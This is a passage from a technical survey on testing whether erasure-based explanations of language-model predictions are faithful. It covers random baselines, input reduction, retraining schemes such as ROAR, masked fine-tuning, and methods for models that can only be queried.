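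The test also provides evidence about replacement operators without using erasure to judge erasure. On average, LIME found more of the planted tokens when it replaced words with a symbol than when it deleted them. For BERT, the unknown-word symbol usually worked better than the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because only the unknown-word symbol occurs during fine-tuning.

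Planted evidence is much cleaner than natural evidence, though. The rule has no exceptions, the tokens have no other meaning and the model follows the rule almost perfectly. Most real predictions draw on many weaker clues, and a method that finds "#0" may not find those. Because we know which tokens matter but not how much each one contributes, we can test a method's ranking but not the size of its scores. Delaunay's planted triggers extended the idea to newer models, but they were also a few words with a fixed role. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, and warn that other shortcuts or networks could give different results.

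### Comparing explanations of translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used the prediction assumption to test faithfulness without altering texts. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs, so a faithful method should score matching words similarly in both. They trained two multilingual models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, matched the words of English texts with those of their translations into four languages, and correlated the matched words' scores.

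Leave-one-out over words averaged a correlation of 0.15, LIME 0.04 and Shapley values 0.23. The best method, which multiplies the gradient by the word vector and takes the length of the result, reached 0.72. Most of this gap tracks whether a method's scores can be negative, so it is weaker evidence against erasure than it appears. Among methods that explain a particular prediction, those whose scores can be negative reached at most 0.23, and those whose scores are always positive reached at least 0.57. When the best method averaged the numbers in the resulting vector instead of taking its length, which allows negative scores, its correlation fell to 0.06.

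The second-best method, layer activation, gives a further reason for doubt. It measures the size of the network's internal values at each word, and its scores are the same whichever output they are supposed to explain, yet it still reached a correlation of 0.70. A method can therefore be very consistent between languages without describing any particular decision. The correlations also tended to be lower in languages where the models were less accurate, where the model itself may treat the two versions differently.

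### Random baselines and a second operator

Current work has returned to erasure with better controls. The small GPT-2 test of replacement symbols was part of ICE (March 2026), in which Basu and Chakraborty compare each explanation with random sets of the same size under two operators, deletion and tokens from other texts. They keep the top-ranked 20% of tokens, remove or replace the others, and calculate

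retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. They do the same for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so about 50% is no better than chance.

In their example, the full text "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty one 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79, and the explanation beats 46 of the 50 random sets (92%). When tokens from other texts fill the gaps, the same explanation gives a score of 0.61, its retention falls to 0.39 and its win rate falls to 68%.

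The main experiment covered seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. These are some of the win rates for attention weights:

| Model and task | Deletion | Tokens from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
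| DeepSeek, long film reviews | 84.6% | 80.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, whether attention or gradients look better depends on the operator. Gradients won 83.7% of comparisons with deletion and 83.4% with replacement, but they ranked second to attention with one operator and far ahead of it with the other. On long reviews, four of the seven models instead had higher win rates with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades it severely, while replacement preserves its length.

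These examples are the extremes. Across all 28 combinations of model and task, half the differences between operators were smaller than 3 percentage points. In five of the 28, changing the operator moved attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both operators and treating a disagreement as uncertainty. But agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both operators produce broken text and could share a bias.

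With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had win rates below 50% against the random baseline, and 14 of those 18 came from gradients. In some film reviews, gradients ranked the word "a" highest, above the adjectives that expressed the opinion. Six of the 18 win rates are within 3 points of 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance, though Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 explanations worse than random.

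Basu and Chakraborty also compared ICE with ERASER's measures on steps of written reasoning, and the verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of these, only ERASER's verdict was positive, because removing almost any steps damaged the answer. But Basu and Chakraborty themselves chose to count a raw score above 0.5 as a positive verdict. DeYoung and colleagues had published random baselines next to their own scores, and using them would have avoided some of these errors.

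ICE tests the model that people use, unlike methods that first retrain it on erased text. But ICE's results depend on the prompt. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded the instructions for GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate of attention fell from 72.7% to 43.4%.

### Controlling how much text remains

A fair comparison also has to leave the same amount of text for every method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a popular pair of measures doesn't. These "soft" measures treat each attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping a word. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector in about 80% of random trials, and in the rest a vector of zeros replaces it. The trials for comprehensiveness reverse these probabilities, so that high-scoring words usually disappear.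 The measures are

soft sufficiency = (D(all zeros) − D(important words kept)) / D(all zeros)

soft comprehensiveness = D(important words removed) / D(all zeros)

where D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. Negative values of soft sufficiency count as 0, and higher is better for both measures.

A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, which raises its sufficiency even if its ranking is useless. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while DeepLIFT, a gradient method, kept 20 words and had a sufficiency of 0.087. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had a higher sufficiency than random scores, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

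Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 would keep an average of 1.1 of three words. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, would keep 1.6 without changing the ranking. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models in the main experiment, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores did better on average than at least two real methods on each model, and on short film reviews they had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods for one of the models.

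Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. But for one of them, the average over five datasets depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the figures reach 2.4 while most others are below 0.8. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth on that model. Huang and Chan also report that methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remains. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly. Their test still relies on vectors of zeros, which may differ from anything in natural text.

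### Fixing what the scores explain

All these tests assume that everyone agrees on the output being explained. For a classifier there is usually only one candidate, but a language model produces an answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

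- the number being explained, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed
- the output, which may be one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- which parts of the input can receive a score

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict that an adjective comes next, so they may deserve high scores if the question is what made "noir" likely at that point. If the question is which word of the prompt led to "noir", the answer should be "black".

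Nguyen measured how much this matters using Integrated Gradients on 120 general-knowledge questions. When all tokens were eligible for attribution, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. When only the prompt was eligible, the ranking of its tokens correlated at just 0.63 with their ranking when all tokens were eligible.

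An erasure test that matches the explanation should alter only the eligible parts, keep the rest fixed and measure the same number that the scores explain. If the scores explain a whole answer, the test should remove a word from the prompt and recalculate the probability of the original answer, because letting the model write a new answer would test something else. In Nguyen's test of this kind, Integrated Gradients beat random rankings for 91% of tokens when the top-ranked parts were removed first, and for 78% when they were restored first. Nguyen used only short answers and one explanation method, so these figures may not hold more widely.

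Leave-one-out rankings are less sensitive to some of these choices. In Nguyen's experiments, explaining a token's probability instead of its log-probability changed the ranking considerably (the correlation was 0.47). Leave-one-out ranks words the same way for both, and for log-odds. It also scores each prompt word with everything else in place, so scoring the model's own earlier words too adds entries to the ranking without reordering the prompt's words. With Shapley values, that order can change, because the coalitions would also remove words the model had already written.

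## When erased text is unlike anything the model has seen

Random baselines and equal amounts of retained text make erasure tests fairer. But the model still processes text that nobody would write, and its output on such text may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated the problem with a procedure they call input reduction. Most explanations draw attention to the words with the highest scores, but input reduction removes the words with the lowest:

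1. Give each word a leave-one-out score for the model's prediction.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, as long as the prediction stays the same.

The result is the last text that still produces the original prediction. Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients to save time, and report that this selected the same words as removing each one. To find shorter texts, they also ran a wider search that considered the five lowest-scoring words at each step.

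If low scores mark unimportant words, the words left at the end should be the ones the model needs. One of the models answers questions from the SQuAD dataset by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. In the main example, the paragraph describes how Tesla received $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system but spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction cut the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

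The average SQuAD question shrank from 11.5 words to 2.3. In SNLI, where the task is to judge how a second sentence relates to a first, the second sentence shrank from 7.5 words to 1.5. Questions about pictures in the VQA dataset shrank from 6.2 words to 2.3. The SQuAD paragraph, the first SNLI sentence and the VQA picture stayed complete.

Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and showed the full inputs to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced inputs to another. The table gives the workers' accuracy in per cent, and its last column covers inputs reduced after an attempted fix.

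| Task | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The model kept its correct answer on every reduced input by design, but people often could not find that answer. Workers also compared each reduced input with an equal number of random words from the same text. They preferred the reduced input only 42% to 62% of the time, so the remaining words looked almost random to them.

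To fix this, Feng and colleagues taught the models to be unsure about such fragments. They reduced all the training examples, then fine-tuned each model to give the correct answer a high probability on ordinary examples and to spread probability evenly over the possible answers (high entropy) on reduced ones. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The average reduced input grew to 5.0 words for SQuAD, 2.2 for SNLI and 2.9 for VQA, and the Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. People did better on most of the new reduced inputs, but still worse than on full ones.

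Not all of these results are evidence against leave-one-out. In another example, a paragraph describes where two football teams practised for the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" had the lowest score. Removing it made the question impossible to answer, but the model's answer stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues point out that the low score was correct because the model did neglect the team's name, so the fault lay with the model.

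The scores change more erratically as the removals continue. In a question about which company won a free advertisement in a contest run by QuickBooks, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after "QuickBooks" was removed. A score describes a word's effect in one particular text, which is a fragment after a few removals.

### From strange inputs to misleading scores

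The argument that strange inputs undermine erasure scores has three steps:

1. Erased inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data.
2. On such inputs, the output depends partly on things other than evidence the model learned from data, such as the random numbers its training started from.
3. An erasure score depends on the output for an erased input, so it mixes learned evidence with these other influences.

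*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the second step with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask symbol that was not in the dictionary. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting points, both give "awful" a probability of 0.97 for "negative". If one copy returns 0.50 for the mask symbol and the other returns 0.90, the word's score, which is the drop in probability, is 0.47 in the first copy and 0.07 in the second. The copies may agree on every word in the dictionary, so the difference in scores doesn't come from anything they learned from it.

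The distortion can go in either direction. Kim and colleagues expect networks to lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which makes unimportant words look important. Feng and colleagues' models stayed confident, which can make important words look unimportant. But input reduction always removes the word whose loss lowers confidence least, so it tends to end with fragments that the model is unusually confident about.

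Feng and colleagues also report a result that weakens the second step. They gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. With three equally common labels, agreement by chance would be about 33%. Since the designs differed, the models probably agreed because of patterns in the data they both learned from. Other researchers had already found that models can learn to guess many SNLI labels from the second sentence alone. A confident answer to a nonsensical fragment may therefore reflect learned evidence, even if a person would not accept that evidence.

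Hase and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the argument. When replacing words lowers a trained model's confidence, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. A model trained on erased texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different model, and the drop is still real behaviour of this one.

Hase and colleagues reply that people who see a highlighted word expect to learn how the model has come to treat that word as evidence. People don't expect the highlighting to depend on the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. Hase and colleagues call scores that depend on the seed "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

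In practice this is a difference of degree, since the seed also affects a model's predictions on ordinary text. The reply matters less to someone who wants to know how one deployed model will respond to fragments from users. It is more convincing when readers use the scores to judge what a model learned, as most people do with a heat map.

### Five ways to erase, compared

Hase and colleagues tested which replacement operators disrupt a model least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film-review sentences, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured how far accuracy fell. They used the same positions for every operator, so they attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each operator makes the input.

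The mask symbol and blocked attention did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa but at most 1.61 for BERT. Vectors of zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on film reviews, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Marginalization, which averages over likely substitute words, was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

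This is surprising, because marginalization was supposed to solve the problem of unfamiliar input. Kim and colleagues had left out the mask symbol because they considered it obviously out-of-distribution. But the two papers use different criteria:

| | Kim and colleagues | Hase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | The highest-scoring, up to 20% | Random, from 20% to 80% |
| Replacement during the test | Words from BERT | Each operator's own replacement |
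| Good result | Confidence falls quickly | Accuracy stays high |

Kim and colleagues' criterion rewards a ranking that finds influential words, while Hase and colleagues' rewards an operator that preserves the classifier's answers. A fluent substitute can fail Hase and colleagues' test even when the resulting text is familiar to the model. If "very" replaces "not" in "The film was not good", the classifier should change its answer, but the test counts that change as an error. A mask symbol removes the same evidence without adding any for the opposite label. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the substitutes are misleading rather than unfamiliar.

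The amount of missing text matters too. Kim and colleagues stopped at erasing 20% of the text because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly complete sentences, and its predictions may get worse when too many words are missing. With 80% missing, BERT has to fill in most of the sentence.

The comparison was also uneven. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues removed ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. Marginalization was too slow for this, so they used only one set. With half the tokens removed each time, only about one token in a thousand is missing from all ten versions of a text, so the vote could draw on nearly the whole text. Hase and colleagues don't report how much of marginalization's deficit this explains.

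The ranking of the other four operators does not have this problem, and it supports using the mask symbol or blocked attention with models like BERT. The choice isn't fully settled, because Hase and colleagues left out the unknown-word symbol, which usually worked better than the mask symbol in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words.

### Training the model on erased text

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on erased texts as well as complete ones. They added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This improved accuracy on erased texts by up to 22.9 points and removed almost all the differences between the operators they retested, which did not include marginalization. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

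Hase and colleagues defend keeping the original label, even though removing a few words may reverse a text's meaning. They argue that mask symbols mark where words are missing, so the model can learn to classify the text from the remaining evidence while allowing for the gaps. This works when the gaps are visible, but deletion can turn "The film was not good" into "The film was good", and the model would learn to classify the second sentence as negative with no sign that a word is missing. Hase and colleagues still include deletion among the operators they recommend for this kind of training.

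The training also changed the results of erasure tests. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words to find the best scores they could for ordinary and specially trained BERT models. On yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On SNLI, the best sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4 points. The negative score means the ordinary model was slightly more confident when given a few selected words than when given the full text, much as the word "did" raised confidence in the Tesla example.

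They conclude that unfamiliar input makes it easier to push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1, which inflates the scores of ordinary models. This is plausible, but comprehensiveness could also be lower for another reason. The extra training rewards a model for keeping its answer when words are removed, so removing them should have less effect even if unfamiliarity played no part.

### Searching for the best explanation

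The same experiments compared LIME with methods that search directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. The simplest, random search, tries about a thousand random sets of the required size and keeps the best. LIME had worse sufficiency than random search in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

That does not mean LIME's words were worse than random words, because random search had two advantages. It directly optimises the measure used in the comparison, while LIME builds one ranking that is then scored once at each size. It could also use 1,000 runs of the model for each of four sizes, while LIME used about 1,000 runs for all four. When Hase and colleagues gave both approaches the same total number of runs, search methods were significantly better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in 8. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of ten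 cases even when random search had the larger budget.

Hase and colleagues' method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets of words, repeatedly swaps words in and out of each set, and keeps a change only if the measure improves. On the yes-or-no questions, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 with ordinary models, against 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME. On short film reviews, where they could check every possible set, it found the best sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness.

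Even the best set can omit tokens that the model used, as with De Cao and colleagues' digit-counting network. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its objective and that the objective is wrong. If an explanation should include every token the model used, researchers have to define "used" precisely, and could then search for sets that meet that definition.

### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing explanations of image classifiers by retraining. Its method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses the explanation to rank the pixels of every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the ranking found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further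 than after removing random ones.

They showed why retraining matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels. A network with 76.68% accuracy on complete images fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on altered images reached 63.53%. The altered images still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it. The gap doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone, because a new network can also learn to use pixels the original didn't use.

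Hooker and colleagues tested this more directly on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, so the ranking appeared to work. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

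Under ROAR, three common methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random rankings on real images. All three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Two methods that combine the gradients from several noisy copies of an image did far better.

Pham and colleagues used ROAR on text to compare deletion with input marginalization. They removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that each method ranked highest from film-review examples, then trained five BERT classifiers on each altered dataset. At 10%, average accuracy was 74.59% for deletion and 76.22% for marginalization, a small advantage for deletion because removing more important tokens should lower accuracy more. The other five comparisons, including three in which BERT filled the gaps, showed no significant difference. One significant result in six could be due to chance, but no comparison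 significantly favoured marginalization.

### Redundant words and recursive ROAR

ROAR can misjudge an explanation when the text is redundant. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explanation may correctly identify "great" as the word a model used. But when ROAR masks "great" everywhere and retrains the model, the new model can learn from "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks wrong.

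Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, uses the retrained model to compute new importance scores, and masks another 10%. If the new model depends on "liked", a faithful method should now rank that word highly, and the next round will mask it. Plotting performance against the share of masked tokens gives a curve. The summary score is the area between this curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking that destroys performance at once, so a ranking no better than random scores zero.

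Madsen and colleagues tested gradient methods and attention on eight datasets, but no erasure method. These are some of the results, with bAbI-3 standing for questions about short artificial stories:

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
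| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients was the best method tested for RoBERTa on SNLI but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. Some figures are very uncertain, especially the −27.9, but the larger differences support the conclusion that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. This agrees with Bastings and colleagues' results from planted words.

Retraining can also leak the correct label. The scores explain that label, so the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, but may leave it visible in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues say this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. Recomputing the scores reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

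### Masked fine-tuning

ROAR tests explanations on retrained networks, not on the model that someone wanted to explain. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid this by preparing one model in advance and using it to make predictions, explain them and test the explanations. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch complete and masks between 0% and 100% of the tokens in each text in the other half, with the share varying from text to text. Hase and colleagues had used only four fixed shares.

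On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and training the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed on two artificial datasets. The paper also has direct evidence that ordinary models mishandle erased text. When every token was masked, normally fine-tuned models did worse than always predicting the most common label. Models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as that baseline, which is reasonable when there is no text to read.

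The test compared the model's internal activity on each partly masked text with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. Only models fine-tuned with masking passed consistently. A pass means the test found no sign of unfamiliar input, but the input could still have been unfamiliar.

They then masked tokens in order of importance, as in recursive ROAR but without retraining. The table gives the area between each method's curve and the random curve, this time without dividing by the ideal area. "Signed" scores distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, and "unsigned" scores keep only the size of the effect.

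| Method | Film-review sentences | bAbI-2 (artificial stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that erasure methods are consistently the most faithful. The results on film reviews support this, but on bAbI-2 leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients are practically tied. Having signed scores makes more difference than using erasure, because masking by signed scores can push the model all the way to the opposite label. The circularity also remains, because leave-one-out and the test both mask tokens.

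They also could not measure whether masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful, because the same test would be invalid on an ordinary model. The method was designed for models like RoBERTa that learned to fill in masked tokens, not for those that predict the next token. For models that follow instructions, they mention the simpler option of stating in the prompt that parts of the text may be redacted.

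### Small disturbances instead of erasure

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the problem in next-token models without training. It leaves every token in place and adds random noise to its vector. For each token, it finds the most noise that can be added before the model's predicted next token changes. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and scores each token by how much the prediction's probability falls.

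On six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, this method had the best average faithfulness on all three datasets. When the models continued biographies, it scored 5.58, compared with 3.67 for the next best method, erasing tokens. But Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the "soft" measures, which Huang and Chan later found give higher scores to methods that keep more of the text. Input with a small amount of noise may also still be unfamiliar to the model, because the altered vector doesn't correspond to any actual token.

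Adding noise requires access to the model's token vectors, and the other remedies require more. Feng and colleagues, Hase and colleagues, and the masked fine-tuning paper all change the model's weights, while ROAR trains new models for every method and every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered image datasets and train five networks on each. Someone who can only send text to a company's model and read its output can't use any of these remedies.

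## Explaining a language model that can only be queried

Many of the strongest language models are available only as a service, and the company keeps the weights. Outside users can't block attention or insert a mask symbol, so they can erase text only by deleting or replacing it. The output is harder to work with than a classifier's probability, because a chat service usually returns a paragraph, which can differ each time someone sends the same prompt. Each request also costs money.

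Services differ in how much they reveal, and this decides which methods can run:

- If the service returns only text, the user has to compare answers with each other.
- If it also returns probabilities, the user may be able to measure how likely the original answer remains after a deletion.
- If the weights are public, anyone can read attention weights and gradients, and the model is no longer a black box.

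Probabilities help only if the service can score an answer the user chooses. Suppose a model answered "Houston", and we want to know how likely that answer is after we delete a sentence from the prompt. If the service lists only the five most likely next tokens, "Houston" may no longer be among them. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore assume access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary whenever they use probabilities.

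### Turning an answer into a number

Leave-one-out subtracts one number from another, so when a model returns only text, the user first needs a rule for turning that text into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such a rule a scalarizer. Their method, MExGen, explains summaries of a document and answers to questions about it.

When probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens:

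S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(token t of the original answer | x and the answer's earlier tokens)

Here x is the altered prompt and ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. If it returns only text, it has to write a new answer to the altered prompt, and a second program measures how similar the new answer is to the original one.

The paper illustrates this with a short text about Beyoncé that includes the words "Born and raised in Houston". Asked where she was born, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston." Removing "and raised" from the text changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which has a similarity of 0.4 to the original. Removing everything about Houston changes it to "Not in the context", with a similarity of 0.01. The words "and raised" therefore account for a drop of 0.6, although the answer names the same birthplace with or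 without them. That score is reasonable for explaining the wording of the answer but misleading for explaining why the model said Houston.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five text-only scalarizers on models whose probabilities they could also read. They ranked the parts of each text once with log-probabilities and once with each scalarizer. The last two columns give the correlation between the two rankings for DistilBART's news summaries and Flan-T5-Large's answers.

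| Scalarizer | How it compares the new answer with the original | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Matches their tokens by the similarity of their vectors | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Sentence similarity | Compares one vector for each whole answer | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Entailment | Estimates the log-odds that one follows from the other | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| SUMM | Asks how readily a summarization model would produce the original from the new one | 0.46 | 0.39 |
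| BARTScore | Does nearly the same as SUMM, with log-probabilities | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Of the five text-only rules, BERTScore and sentence similarity agree best with log-probabilities on summaries, while all five do almost equally well on questions. On summaries, the rules agree with one another much better (0.68 to 0.95) than any of them agrees with log-probabilities. This suggests that the main difference from log-probabilities comes from having the model write a new answer, which all five rules require. In these experiments the models always chose the most likely next token, so a deletion that lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 can leave the text unchanged. A text-only rule then gives that deletion a score of zero.

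In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations from BERTScore better reflected how the model had produced its summary, and 35% preferred those from log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that nothing may sometimes be lost by having access only to the text. But the participants couldn't see how the model worked, so their answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The correlations are better evidence of what is lost, and they show that a text-only ranking can differ a good deal from one based on probabilities.

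### When the same prompt gives different answers

Always choosing the most likely token avoids random variation, but chat services usually sample each token according to its probability. An erasure test that queries the model once with a word and once without it can therefore find an effect that isn't there or miss a real one.

Suppose a model tells a patient to go to hospital in 70% of its answers and to wait at home in the other 30%, whatever the patient's name. If we ask once with the real name and once with another, the two answers will differ with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the name will seem to matter in 42% of such tests. Now suppose that changing "severe" to "strong" lowers the share of hospital answers to 40%. If we ask once with each wording, the two answers will still agree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, so 46% of such tests will miss the effect.

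Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare sets of answers instead. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, collects many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, turns each answer into a vector, and calculates the energy distance between the two sets:

E = 2 × (average distance between an original and an altered answer) − (average distance between two original answers) − (average distance between two altered answers)

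The last two terms subtract the variation that would be there anyway. In the hospital example, we can count the distance as 1 if two answers give different advice and 0 if they agree. For the name, E = 2 × 0.42 − 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. For "severe", E = 2 × 0.54 − 0.42 − 0.48 = 0.18. (The paper writes the formula with similarities, which would reverse the sign, but its code uses distances.)

Two samples of answers to the same prompt will usually differ, so the method also needs to establish how large E could be by chance. Several hundred times, it pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates E. The p-value is the share of these random splits with an E at least as large as the real one. The paper's sample code draws 40 answers per prompt. If 28 of 40 answers to the original prompt and 16 of 40 answers to the altered prompt recommend hospital, a little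 over 1% of random splits would differ at least as much.

Rauba and colleagues wanted to approximate a very small change to the input, so instead of deleting words, they had GPT-4 suggest close substitutes, such as "accused", "respondent" and "litigant" for "defendant". A low score therefore means that rewording made little difference, but the answer might still depend heavily on the prompt mentioning a defendant at all.

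Sampling also requires many answers from the model. A prompt with 60 different words and three substitutes for each takes 180 × 40 + 40 = 7,240 answers. Testing 60 words at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms on average if no word mattered.

In the paper's clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is stable. They also compared word rankings across seven models and found weak correlations, 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and at most 0.44 for any pair. They conclude that models are sensitive to different words. That may be true, but if few words in a prompt have a detectable effect, much of the ranking is noise, and even two runs of the same model could produce different rankings.

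### The price of a long prompt

Leave-one-out for a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,001 requests, one with the full prompt and one with each token removed, for a total of 4 million input tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, with 100-token answers, the explanation costs about $5. Drawing 40 answers for each version raises this to about $200 if the service charges for the prompt every time. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples the number of input tokens. By Delaunay's estimates, 512 coalitions take between 4 and 41 minutes with an ordinary model that writes longer answers.

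MExGen saves requests by starting with large pieces of text and dividing only the most important ones. Suppose the 2,000 tokens make up ten paragraphs, each with five sentences of 30 words:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, then remove each paragraph in turn (11 requests).
2. Divide the two highest-scoring paragraphs into sentences and remove each of these (10 requests).
3. Divide the two highest-scoring sentences into words and remove each of these (60 requests).

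This takes 81 requests, compared with 1,501 for perturbing every word. The paper's experiments used only two levels, going from sentences to phrases for summaries and from sentences to words for questions.

The saving depends on the first step finding the right paragraphs. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both may score near zero, as "awful" and "dreadful" did, and the search skips their contents. A paragraph can also score near zero because one of its sentences supports the answer and another counts against it.

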